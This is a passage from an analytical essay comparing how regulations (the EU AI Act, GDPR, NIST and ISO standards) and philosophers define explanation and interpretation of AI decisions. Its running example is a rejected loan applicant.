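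EU lawmakers did not postpone the chapter containing Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, confirms that the Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026, so the right formally applies already. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply to Annex III until December 2027.

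A provision on older systems adds to the doubt. If a high-risk system was on the market before the high-risk rules start to apply, the Act covers its operators only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, and their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030. Every scoring program that a private bank uses in December 2026 is an older system in this sense. On a literal reading, the bank's customers could not use Article 86 yet, and they might never be able to if the program stays the same. A court might read the provisions differently, but for now a borrower would be wiser to rely on the GDPR.

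### Standards that name the two demands separately

The clearest separation between truth and understanding comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its voluntary guidance *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021; NIST IR 8312).

| Principle | What it requires | Loan letter that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The system supplies evidence or reasons for its output or process | Neither |
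| Meaningful | The intended audience understands the explanation | The letter about account age |
| Explanation accuracy | The explanation correctly reflects how the system produced its output | The letter about income |
| Knowledge limits | The system operates only within its design and when it is confident enough | Neither, on the facts given |

Under the first principle, something counts as an explanation whether or not it is correct or anyone can understand it, so NIST's "explanation" is what Kasirzadeh's account would treat as merely an offered explanation. The third principle adds the requirement of truth. Phillips and colleagues distinguish this from decision accuracy, which is whether the system's answer is right, so the lender could truthfully explain a bad decision or give a false reason for a good one.

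Whether an explanation is meaningful depends on who receives it, and can change as that person gains experience with the system. How correctly it reflects the system doesn't depend on the audience, so the letter about income would still be false if the lender sent it to an engineer.

The document blurs this distinction slightly when it discusses detail. It allows measures of explanation accuracy to be flexible, because a simple explanation may leave out nuances that only experts need. One of its examples is the weather alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", which might not count as highly accurate because it omits the reason forecasters issued it. If there is a tornado in the area, though, the warning is accurate but incomplete, and how complete an explanation should be depends on the audience. A standard that measured accuracy and completeness separately would make it harder for a company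 to defend a false explanation as a simplified one.

The remaining principle covers cases where the system should not give an answer. For instance, a program that identifies birds should report that it can't find a bird in a photograph of an apple. A lender might need a program to flag an applicant who has no credit accounts and therefore no average account age. A true and readable explanation of the score wouldn't help if the program had no basis for scoring that person.

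NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework defines two terms whose meanings machine-learning researchers dispute. Explainability concerns a representation of the mechanisms by which a system works, and interpretability concerns what its output means given its intended purpose. Broniatowski, who also worked on the four principles, had already argued in NIST IR 8367 that these are distinct requirements. For the loan applicant, the mechanism is the calculation that produced 20, and the meaning of 20 is that she falls below this lender's minimum for a loan.

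The framework associates explainability with how a system reached a decision and interpretability with why. Kasirzadeh's account assigns why-questions to explanation, so readers can't assume that the two use these terms in the same way. The framework's definitions also don't separate truth from understanding as clearly as the four principles do. Its definition of explainability refers to a representation of a mechanism but doesn't require that representation to be accurate.

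International standards again combine the demands for truth and understanding. ISO/IEC 22989, which standardises AI vocabulary, defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that people can understand. The letter about income doesn't meet this definition because income didn't influence the result, and neither does the one about account age, because an ordinary reader can't understand it. A note to the definition adds that explaining why a system did something doesn't involve arguing that it was the best thing to do.

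The applicant can then decide whether to accept the reason. She may understand that her accounts were too new and still think this a poor reason to refuse somebody who has never paid late. Górski's proposal would also require the lender to justify the rule. Under the current GDPR, she can ask for human review, give her point of view and contest the refusal if the decision was solely automated and the lender relied on her consent or on needing the decision for a contract.

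## Where else has the line been drawn, and can it be drawn at all?

A borrower may think a lender's reason is poor but still accept that it was the lender's actual reason. In Kasirzadeh's terms, the reason is explanation, and the borrower's objection is interpretation because it depends on her own norms. Other authors use the same two terms but draw the line elsewhere, and two of their accounts would count part of the reason itself as interpretation.

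### Making an explanation easier to understand

Contrary to a common view, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that a neural network can be explained even if it is too complicated to understand. They discuss an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms into four classes of breast density and agreed with expert assessments 90% of the time in a clinic. To explain why it classified a particular image as "dense", a researcher could list every weight, connection and pixel value, add the rule that the network outputs the most probable class, and deduce the answer. The deduction would be sound, although nobody could keep all of it in mind.

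Their indefeasibility thesis is that making an explanation more complex never makes the thing it explains less explainable. They defend it using four models of explanation from the philosophy of science. On the deductive-nomological model, an explanation is a sound deduction that needs at least one law. For example, a steel bearing moves across a table because magnetic fields attract ferrous metals and somebody has brought a magnet close. Suppose the law about magnetic fields, *L*, is replaced with more detailed laws *L*₁ to *L*ₙ that together imply it. Since the movement follows from *L* and the observations, it also follows from the new laws and the same observations. The new explanation is harder to follow, but it is still a deduction from laws.

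The inductive-statistical model covers events that are only probable. Further facts may raise or lower the probability, but the kind of reasoning stays the same. Of the other two models, one explains an event by the causal processes that interacted to produce it, and the other by the parts of a mechanism and what each part does, however many parts there are.

Complexity makes things harder to understand. Erasmus and colleagues hold that to understand something, a person needs an explanation of it and must also meet some further condition, such as grasping the explanation. Whether someone meets that condition depends partly on them. On this view, being able to explain something is necessary for understanding it, but not sufficient.

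This sets a low bar for explanations. If somebody explains why salt dissolved and adds irrelevant remarks about the salt being under a magic spell, Erasmus and colleagues still count the result as an explanation, though a worse one. By that standard, a company could give Nora millions of parameters, most of which made no difference to her result, and truthfully say that it had explained her rejection, though she would still need an interpretation.

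In their account, interpreting an explanation means making it more understandable. Interpretation starts with an explanation that somebody finds hard to understand, which they call the interpretandum, and produces a new explanation, the interpretans. Both consist of something to explain, the facts that explain it, and the reasoning that connects them.

They classify interpretations in three ways. An interpretation is partial if it leaves some of an explanation's facts, reasoning or conclusion unchanged, as when a mathematician finds a shorter proof of the same theorem from the same premises. It is total if all three change. Suppose an explanation of the mammogram network mentions a variable *v* throughout, and a researcher discovers that *v* stands for tissue that looks white on the scan. Replacing *v* with this description changes all three.

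An interpretation is local if the new explanation covers only some of the cases that the old one covered. The old explanation is then global by comparison. For example, if a network outputs the absolute value of its input, someone who cares only about positive inputs can use the simpler rule that the output equals the input.

The last distinction concerns how closely the new explanation matches the old one. An approximative interpretation replaces the network's function *f* with a more understandable function *g* whose outputs are similar, for instance one that makes

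∫ (*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))² d*x*

small. An isomorphic interpretation uses an equivalent model in a more familiar form. This can help because understanding depends on form, and a person who understands a sentence in English may not understand its exact equivalent in Finnish. A decision tree can approximate a network to any accuracy, but trees that copy useful networks tend to be very large, and making them smaller costs accuracy. LIME's explanations are both local and approximative.

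Approximation fits awkwardly with the rest of the account. Erasmus and colleagues hold that a statement is an explanation only if it accurately maps onto the world, but a surrogate falsely describes how the network calculates. Their framework still allows surrogates that describe only the network's behaviour, because whoever interprets an explanation has to show how the new explanation relates to the original.

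This kind of interpretation happens before Nora receives anything. An analyst takes the formula, works out that a slightly longer stay in each job would have been enough, and writes that in a letter. How Nora then reads the letter is interpretation in Kasirzadeh's sense, but Erasmus and colleagues would call it understanding or a failure to understand. The two accounts are compatible because they use "interpretation" for different stages.

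### A mechanism and what it means for a decision

*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021) distinguishes explanation from interpretation. An explanation describes the mechanism that produced an output, regardless of what the output means to anyone. An interpretation gives the output a simple meaning that helps a person make a decision. The paper uses the example of a car's "check engine" light. The explanation may be that the car's software detected an irregular flow of fuel, while the interpretation for the driver is that the car needs a mechanic.

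In a longer example, a program recommends rejecting a rental applicant. An analyst would explain the recommendation by reporting that the program is a logistic regression, listing its coefficients, entering the applicant's figures and showing that the predicted probability of success is below the threshold. A person would interpret it by drawing on what they know about renting and concluding that the applicant is a risk because she has no rental history. She can understand this interpretation without knowing any machine learning, and it suggests what she could do about the problem.

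Broniatowski bases the distinction on fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological theory of memory and decision-making. According to this theory, people form several mental representations of the same information. A verbatim representation keeps the exact words or numbers, and a gist keeps the essential meaning. People form the gist in parallel with the verbatim representation rather than extracting it from that representation, and they prefer to decide using the least precise representation that still lets them tell their options apart.

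Within their own field, experts rely on gist more than novices do, but their gists draw on more knowledge. Suppose several programs try to detect malicious accounts, and half of the accounts are malicious. One program is right 52.4% of the time, which a computer scientist will see as essentially no accuracy, because a coin flip would do nearly as well. Another is right only 26.7% of the time. A novice might rank it last, but an expert notices that reversing all its answers would make it right 73.3% of the time. A third never wrongly flags an account. A novice may take this as proof that it is the best, while an expert may find it too good to be true and look for a mistake.

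The novice who ranks the second program last has missed something true about it, so an interpretation can be wrong. But two people can also form different gists without either making a mistake. Suppose a medical program estimates a 5–10% chance that a patient's infection is bacterial. One doctor takes this to mean that antibiotics would almost certainly not help and might cause side effects. Another prescribes them as a precaution. Both accept the estimate, but they disagree about whether it would be worse to prescribe antibiotics unnecessarily or to leave a bacterial infection untreated.

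Broniatowski concludes that systems should give different kinds of users different outputs, because people differ in skills such as numeracy and in traits such as how much they enjoy mental effort. The case for traits is weaker than the case for skills, since Nimmo and colleagues later found few links between laypeople's personality traits and how they used or understood explanations.

The rental example doesn't separate fact from meaning as cleanly as the car example. "She is a risk" is a judgement, but "because she has no rental history" is a claim about why the program recommended rejection. If the program had ignored rental history and marked her down for her income, the interpretation would be false, however useful she found it. Checking it would require the coefficients, and Broniatowski notes that an analyst could find from them that rental history made the largest contribution. On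 Kasirzadeh's account, that finding would be part of the explanation.

Broniatowski therefore mostly distinguishes detailed statements from simple ones, or statements that suit a developer from those that suit a user. This distinction is useful for designing a screen or a letter. It is less useful to an applicant who suspects that the simple statement is untrue, because calling it an "interpretation" might suggest that it is just one way of looking at the matter.

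### Describing facts and giving them meaning

*XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues, 2021) begins with the lowest-level facts about a model, such as its parameters, equations and gradients, which are beyond dispute unless the software has a bug. It defines an explanation as the process of describing such facts in a way that helps people understand something related to them, and interpretation as "the assignment of meaning (to an explanation)".

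A heatmap over a photograph of a chicken shows a number for each part of the picture. To read it, people first need to agree on what the colours stand for, such as red for high numbers. They may then conclude from high numbers on the beak that the network recognised the chicken by its beak. Palacio and colleagues treat both steps as assigning meaning, but only the first depends on agreement. Blue could stand for high numbers if everybody knew the code, whereas the claim about the beak is true or false whatever people agree on.

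Palacio and colleagues recognise that people can contest an assigned meaning and that ambiguity can lead to misinterpretation. But they also write that interpretations are valid as long as their statements cohere. Coherence is too weak a test for claims like the one about the beak, since even the story that Nora has a restless streak and the job suits somebody settled is coherent.

Palacio and colleagues' account is strictest about causes. They apply it to LIME, SHAP and MDNet, a network that writes diagnoses of bladder cancer, and find that none of the three methods justifies a causal interpretation. For each word it writes, MDNet produces a 14-by-14 grid of numbers over the image, which its designers describe as the model's attention. The grid is a fact about the network, but the idea that the network wrote a word because of the region with the highest numbers is an interpretation. Other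 researchers have disputed whether attention supports it.

Palacio and colleagues also hold that whether an output answers a "why" question depends on how it is interpreted. This reverses Kasirzadeh's usage, in which the explanation is the true answer to "Why was Nora rejected?" In their version, the explanation supplies numbers, which answer the question only when somebody gives them a causal meaning. This has a practical advantage, because it makes an analyst state what a method computed separately from what the result is supposed to show. Many of the errors that tests of explanation methods uncover are made in moving from the first statement to the second. But the answer is not a matter of opinion just because it falls under "interpretation".

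Zhong distinguishes sense-giving from sense-reading, and defines explainability as the capacity to construct and communicate an account meant to make something understandable. The account must include reasons or causes only when the evidence warrants them. Zhong defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can get a meaningful understanding from something, such as a model, an event or another person's account.

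Zhong divides the work of explaining into five roles. Three extract evidence from the data, the model and its outputs. An optional fourth runs additional analyses such as SHAP. The fifth, aggregation, selects claims and words them for a particular audience, but may not add new ones. Each claim carries a record of its source, the operation that produced it, its scope, its assumptions and its limits. For SHAP, the record must include the population that sets the reference point. If a language model writes a reason that nobody can trace to evidence, the analyst must mark it as unresolved.

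A well-documented explanation can still be false, and Zhong leaves truth to separate tests. It can also be incomplete. The record may show exactly how a program found a counterfactual, such as a longer stay in each job, but contain no evidence that the applicant could achieve it. If she asked what she should do, such an explanation doesn't answer her question.

A still more permissive definition shows why an account of interpretation needs a standard of correctness. Blandfort, Hees and Patton (2018), in *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis*, define an interpretation as a function from information to meaning that belongs to a particular person, group or computer model. This is useful for comparing how two people label the same tweets, but on this definition alone no interpretation could be wrong, since each is just what somebody makes of the information.

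| Account | What must be true | What varies with the audience | Can an interpretation be wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasmus and colleagues | Both the original explanation and the new one | Which explanation a person can understand | Yes, if the new explanation is false; it also fails if it is no easier to understand |
| Broniatowski | The description of the mechanism | The gist, which depends on a person's knowledge, goals and values | Yes, but different values can also lead to different gists without a mistake |
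| Palacio and colleagues | The low-level facts that the explanation describes | The terms and conventions that a person knows | Yes, because people can misread the description or give it a meaning it doesn't support |
| Zhong | Nothing by definition, since separate tests establish truth | The selection and wording of claims, and what the recipient makes of them | Yes, because the recipient may take a different meaning from the one intended |

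All four accounts leave something for the audience to get right or wrong, so they disagree less than their vocabulary makes it seem. They mainly differ over which side of the line the answer to a why-question belongs on. The accounts that tie the answer to truth, those of Kasirzadeh and of Erasmus and colleagues, suit a rejected applicant best, because she has to know whether she can rely on the answer before she considers what it means for her.

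### Does it depend on who is asking?

These accounts face a deeper objection from philosophers who think a statement is an explanation only in relation to somebody's question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* calls a theory of explanation pragmatic if it must refer to the context or to the interests and beliefs of the people involved. If such a theory is right, facts about a program can't by themselves make a statement an explanation of its output, and Kasirzadeh's line seems to disappear.

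Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, introduces the idea with a story about a tower. A guest complains that its shadow spoils the terrace and asks why it has to be so long. His host replies that he built the tower to honour Marie Antoinette, one foot for each of the 175 years since her birth, and that the shadow's length follows from that height, the sun and the laws of geometry. A maid later tells the guest that the host had killed a woman he loved, and built the tower that high because he had vowed that its shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love. The host uses the tower's height to explain the shadow's length, and the maid does the reverse.

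Van Fraassen's theory treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question and gives every such question three parts:

*Q* = ⟨*P*ₖ, *X*, *R*⟩

The topic *P*ₖ is the statement that the questioner wants explained, for instance that Adam ate the apple. The contrast class *X* contains the topic and its alternatives, such as that he ate the pear. The relevance relation *R* determines what sort of reason counts. If someone asks why blood circulates, "because the heart pumps it" and "to bring oxygen to the tissues" are both true, but they suit different relations. The words "Why did he eat the apple?" don't specify which contrast or relation the questioner has in mind, so both have to come from the context.

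An answer has the form "*P*ₖ, in contrast to the rest of *X*, because *A*". It is true only if the topic *P*ₖ is true, the alternatives in *X* are all false, *A* is true, and *A* bears the relation *R* to the topic and the alternatives. To judge whether a true answer is a good one, people also ask how probable *A* is given what they already accept, how far it favours the topic over the alternatives, and whether another answer does better. In *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, another chapter of the same book, van Fraassen calls the term "explains" "radically context-dependent".

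Peter Achinstein's 1983 book *The Nature of Explanation*, another classic statement of the pragmatic approach, starts with the act of explaining. In his theory, a speaker explains something by speaking with the intention of making it understandable to an audience. Even an incorrect answer can be an explanation if the speaker offers it with the right intention. This is closer to what Kasirzadeh's account would call an offered explanation, so the two accounts differ on this point largely in how they use the word. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* describes a related tradition, in which explanations serve to answer questions and further understanding between individuals.

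Van Fraassen's challenge is harder to answer. The best reply is that the audience chooses the question but not which answer is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar distinction. Everyone can agree that people's interests determine what they want explained, including which contrast they have in mind. The traditional view is threatened only if interests also determine what the explanation is once the question is fully stated.

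The tower example doesn't show that explanations reverse depending on who asks. As the philosophers Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon replied, the shadow didn't cause the tower's height. If the maid is right, the host's desire for a long shadow caused him to build a high tower, which then cast the shadow. Both explanations can be true, and neither reverses when a different person asks.

Erasmus and colleagues give three reasons for preferring traditional models of explanation to pragmatic ones. First, researchers can choose whichever traditional model suits their aims without making explanation depend on the audience. Second, pragmatists accept the basic structure of traditional models, which consists of something to explain, facts that explain it and a connection between them, and only add conditions to it. An account of interpretation built on that structure could be adapted to pragmatic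 theories, though it would need additions. The third reason, which Erasmus and colleagues consider the most important, is that separating explanation from understanding makes it possible to see that complexity harms only understanding.

The first two reasons show that the traditional approach is convenient, which a pragmatist could accept. The third is better because it includes an argument. If people must have an explanation before they can understand something, then a statement can be an explanation even if Nora doesn't understand it. This argument works against anyone who includes understanding in the definition of explanation, as Palacio and colleagues do when they require a description to help people understand. But it doesn't affect van Fraassen's account, in which explanations depend on a contrast and a relevance relation and need not produce understanding.

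### Choosing a reference point

Reference points are a good test of the reply because they are an obvious way for a person's choice to affect an explanation. For the applicant who averaged one year per job, job length contributed −20 points against the average applicant and 0 against applicants from short contracts. In van Fraassen's terms, these are answers to different questions because the contrasts differ. Once somebody has chosen the comparison, the formula determines the answer, so an employer with different goals would still get −20 for job length against the average applicant.

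Van Fraassen's theory rules out some choices of contrast. A why-question presupposes that its topic is true and its alternatives are false, so it makes no sense to ask why Peter rather than Paul has a disease if both have it. Similarly, "Why did you reject her rather than a typical short-contract applicant?" has no true answer, because the company rejected the typical short-contract applicant too. The company should correct the question.

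In practice, a rejected applicant asks "Why me?" without specifying a comparison, so the company chooses one. It may then give a true answer to a question she didn't ask. Zhong's framework guards against this by making the question, including the comparison, an explicit input. For a given question and context, the evidence is the same for every audience, and only the selection and wording of claims vary. If the applicant says she meant something else, the analyst changes the question and starts again.

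Fixing the reference point isn't always enough. The removal company's program, for example, recommends only men who are good lifters, and an analyst might compare a recommended man with a woman who lifts poorly. If the analyst starts with the woman and improves only her lifting, the program still rejects her, so lifting contributes 0. If the analyst starts with the man and worsens only his lifting, he loses the recommendation, so lifting contributes 1. The Shapley value averages the two and gives ½. The program and the two people are the same each time, but the numbers measure different things. The 0 is how much good lifting alone would have helped the woman, the 1 is how much losing it would have hurt the man, and the ½ is lifting's share of the credit when the order of the changes is random.

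The reply still holds if, as van Fraassen proposes, the relevance relation is part of the question. But a pragmatist can then ask what limits the choice of relation. Kitcher and Salmon objected that van Fraassen sets no limit, so any true statement could explain any other. Someone could define a relation of "astral influence" and explain the time of a person's death by the positions of the planets. Van Fraassen can answer that current science doesn't recognise astral influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this makes the limit depend mostly on what scientists currently accept, and gives no guidance when they agree that a theory is true but dispute whether it explains something.

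Researchers who explain machine-learning models have the same kind of dispute. Merrick and Taly showed that the original formulation of SHAP can give lifting half the credit in a program that recommends every man. Lifting is relevant there if relevance means allowing somebody to infer the output, but not if it means making a difference to what the program does.

For questions about why a program produced an output, the second relation is the right one. A fact is relevant if the output would have been different had that fact been different, alone or together with other facts. This rules out the planets, as well as lifting in the program that recommends every man. It allows explanations that cite the program's design, because a different measure of error might have produced a different result. Choosing this relation reflects an interest, since people who ask such questions want to know what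 the program did. But the applicant, the developer and the auditor share that interest, so it doesn't make a statement an explanation for one of them and not for another.

Whether a true answer is the best one available depends more on context, but not entirely. Van Fraassen discusses a university that admitted a smaller proportion of women than of men. When it rejected an applicant called Janet, her sex seemed to be part of the reason. But each department admitted men and women at about the same rate, and women tended to apply to departments that rejected more people. Once we know that Janet applied in history, learning that she is a woman doesn't raise the probability of her rejection, so her choice of department is the better answer to why the university rejected her. An auditor might then ask the separate question of why women applied to those departments.

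In van Fraassen's theory, people have to judge an answer against only part of what they know, because someone who already knows that the university rejected Janet gives her rejection a probability of 1 whatever reason the answer gives. He admits that the theory is incomplete, since he has little to say about how to select that part, and adds that rival theories have the same problem. Two people who accept the same facts may therefore disagree about how much an answer explains, while still agreeing that it is true and that the output depended on what it cites.

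### Does anyone need the concept?

Maya Krishnan's paper *Against Interpretability* questions whether the line is worth drawing. According to Andrea Pederferri's summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, Krishnan argues that terms such as "interpretability" and "explainability" are neither intuitively clear nor easy to implement, and that people tend to want these properties for the sake of something else, such as fairness or privacy. Krishnan therefore thinks people should name those goals and stay open to any method that achieves them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) quotes Krishnan's complaint that the focus on interpretability narrows the options by "characterizing one possible solution as the problem itself".

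A company that wants to treat women fairly, for example, could compare how often its program rejects equally qualified men and women. It could do this without knowing how the program works. If the rates differ, it could retrain the program and measure again. Grote takes a related view of medicine in *The Allure of Simplicity*, arguing that opacity is a problem insofar as it might stop a model from working in new settings or prevent doctors and machines from making good decisions together.

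The criticism has had some effect on interpretability researchers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* reports complaints that researchers have left out comparisons with other approaches and judged their own tools too leniently. It recommends comparing interpretability with the alternatives in every application that matters for safety. That recommendation seems right, and the comparisons would be useful even if the concept were perfectly clear.

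*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) replies that measures of bias can detect only what somebody has thought to measure. To compare rejection rates for men and women, the company needs to know each applicant's sex, which it may not be able to collect. It also has to suspect in advance which groups the program might harm. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. Nobody intended the embeddings' gender bias, and people noticed it only afterwards. Suppose the hiring program marks down people who took time off to care for a relative. If the company has no category for carers, comparing rejection rates won't reveal this, but an explanation that cites a gap in employment might lead somebody to ask about it.

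This reply supports explanations as one way to find unknown problems, which Krishnan could accept. The company might also find the problem by interviewing rejected applicants. Erasmus and colleagues make the more limited claim that defining interpretability isn't pointless just because other solutions exist, especially when so many people confuse it with explanation and understanding.

Krishnan's argument is weakest when a person wants the reason itself or has a right to it. An American lender has to tell a rejected applicant the principal reasons for its decision, and it can't send her a table of fair approval rates instead. Even if the law requires reasons only to prevent discrimination and help people improve their credit, an applicant can't correct a mistake in the age of her accounts if she doesn't know the lender used that figure.

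Alternatives to explanation also require distinguishing facts from what people take them to mean. The university's admission rates were correct, and anyone could have measured them without asking how the departments made their decisions. But a reader who concluded from them that departments were turning women away because of their sex would have been wrong.
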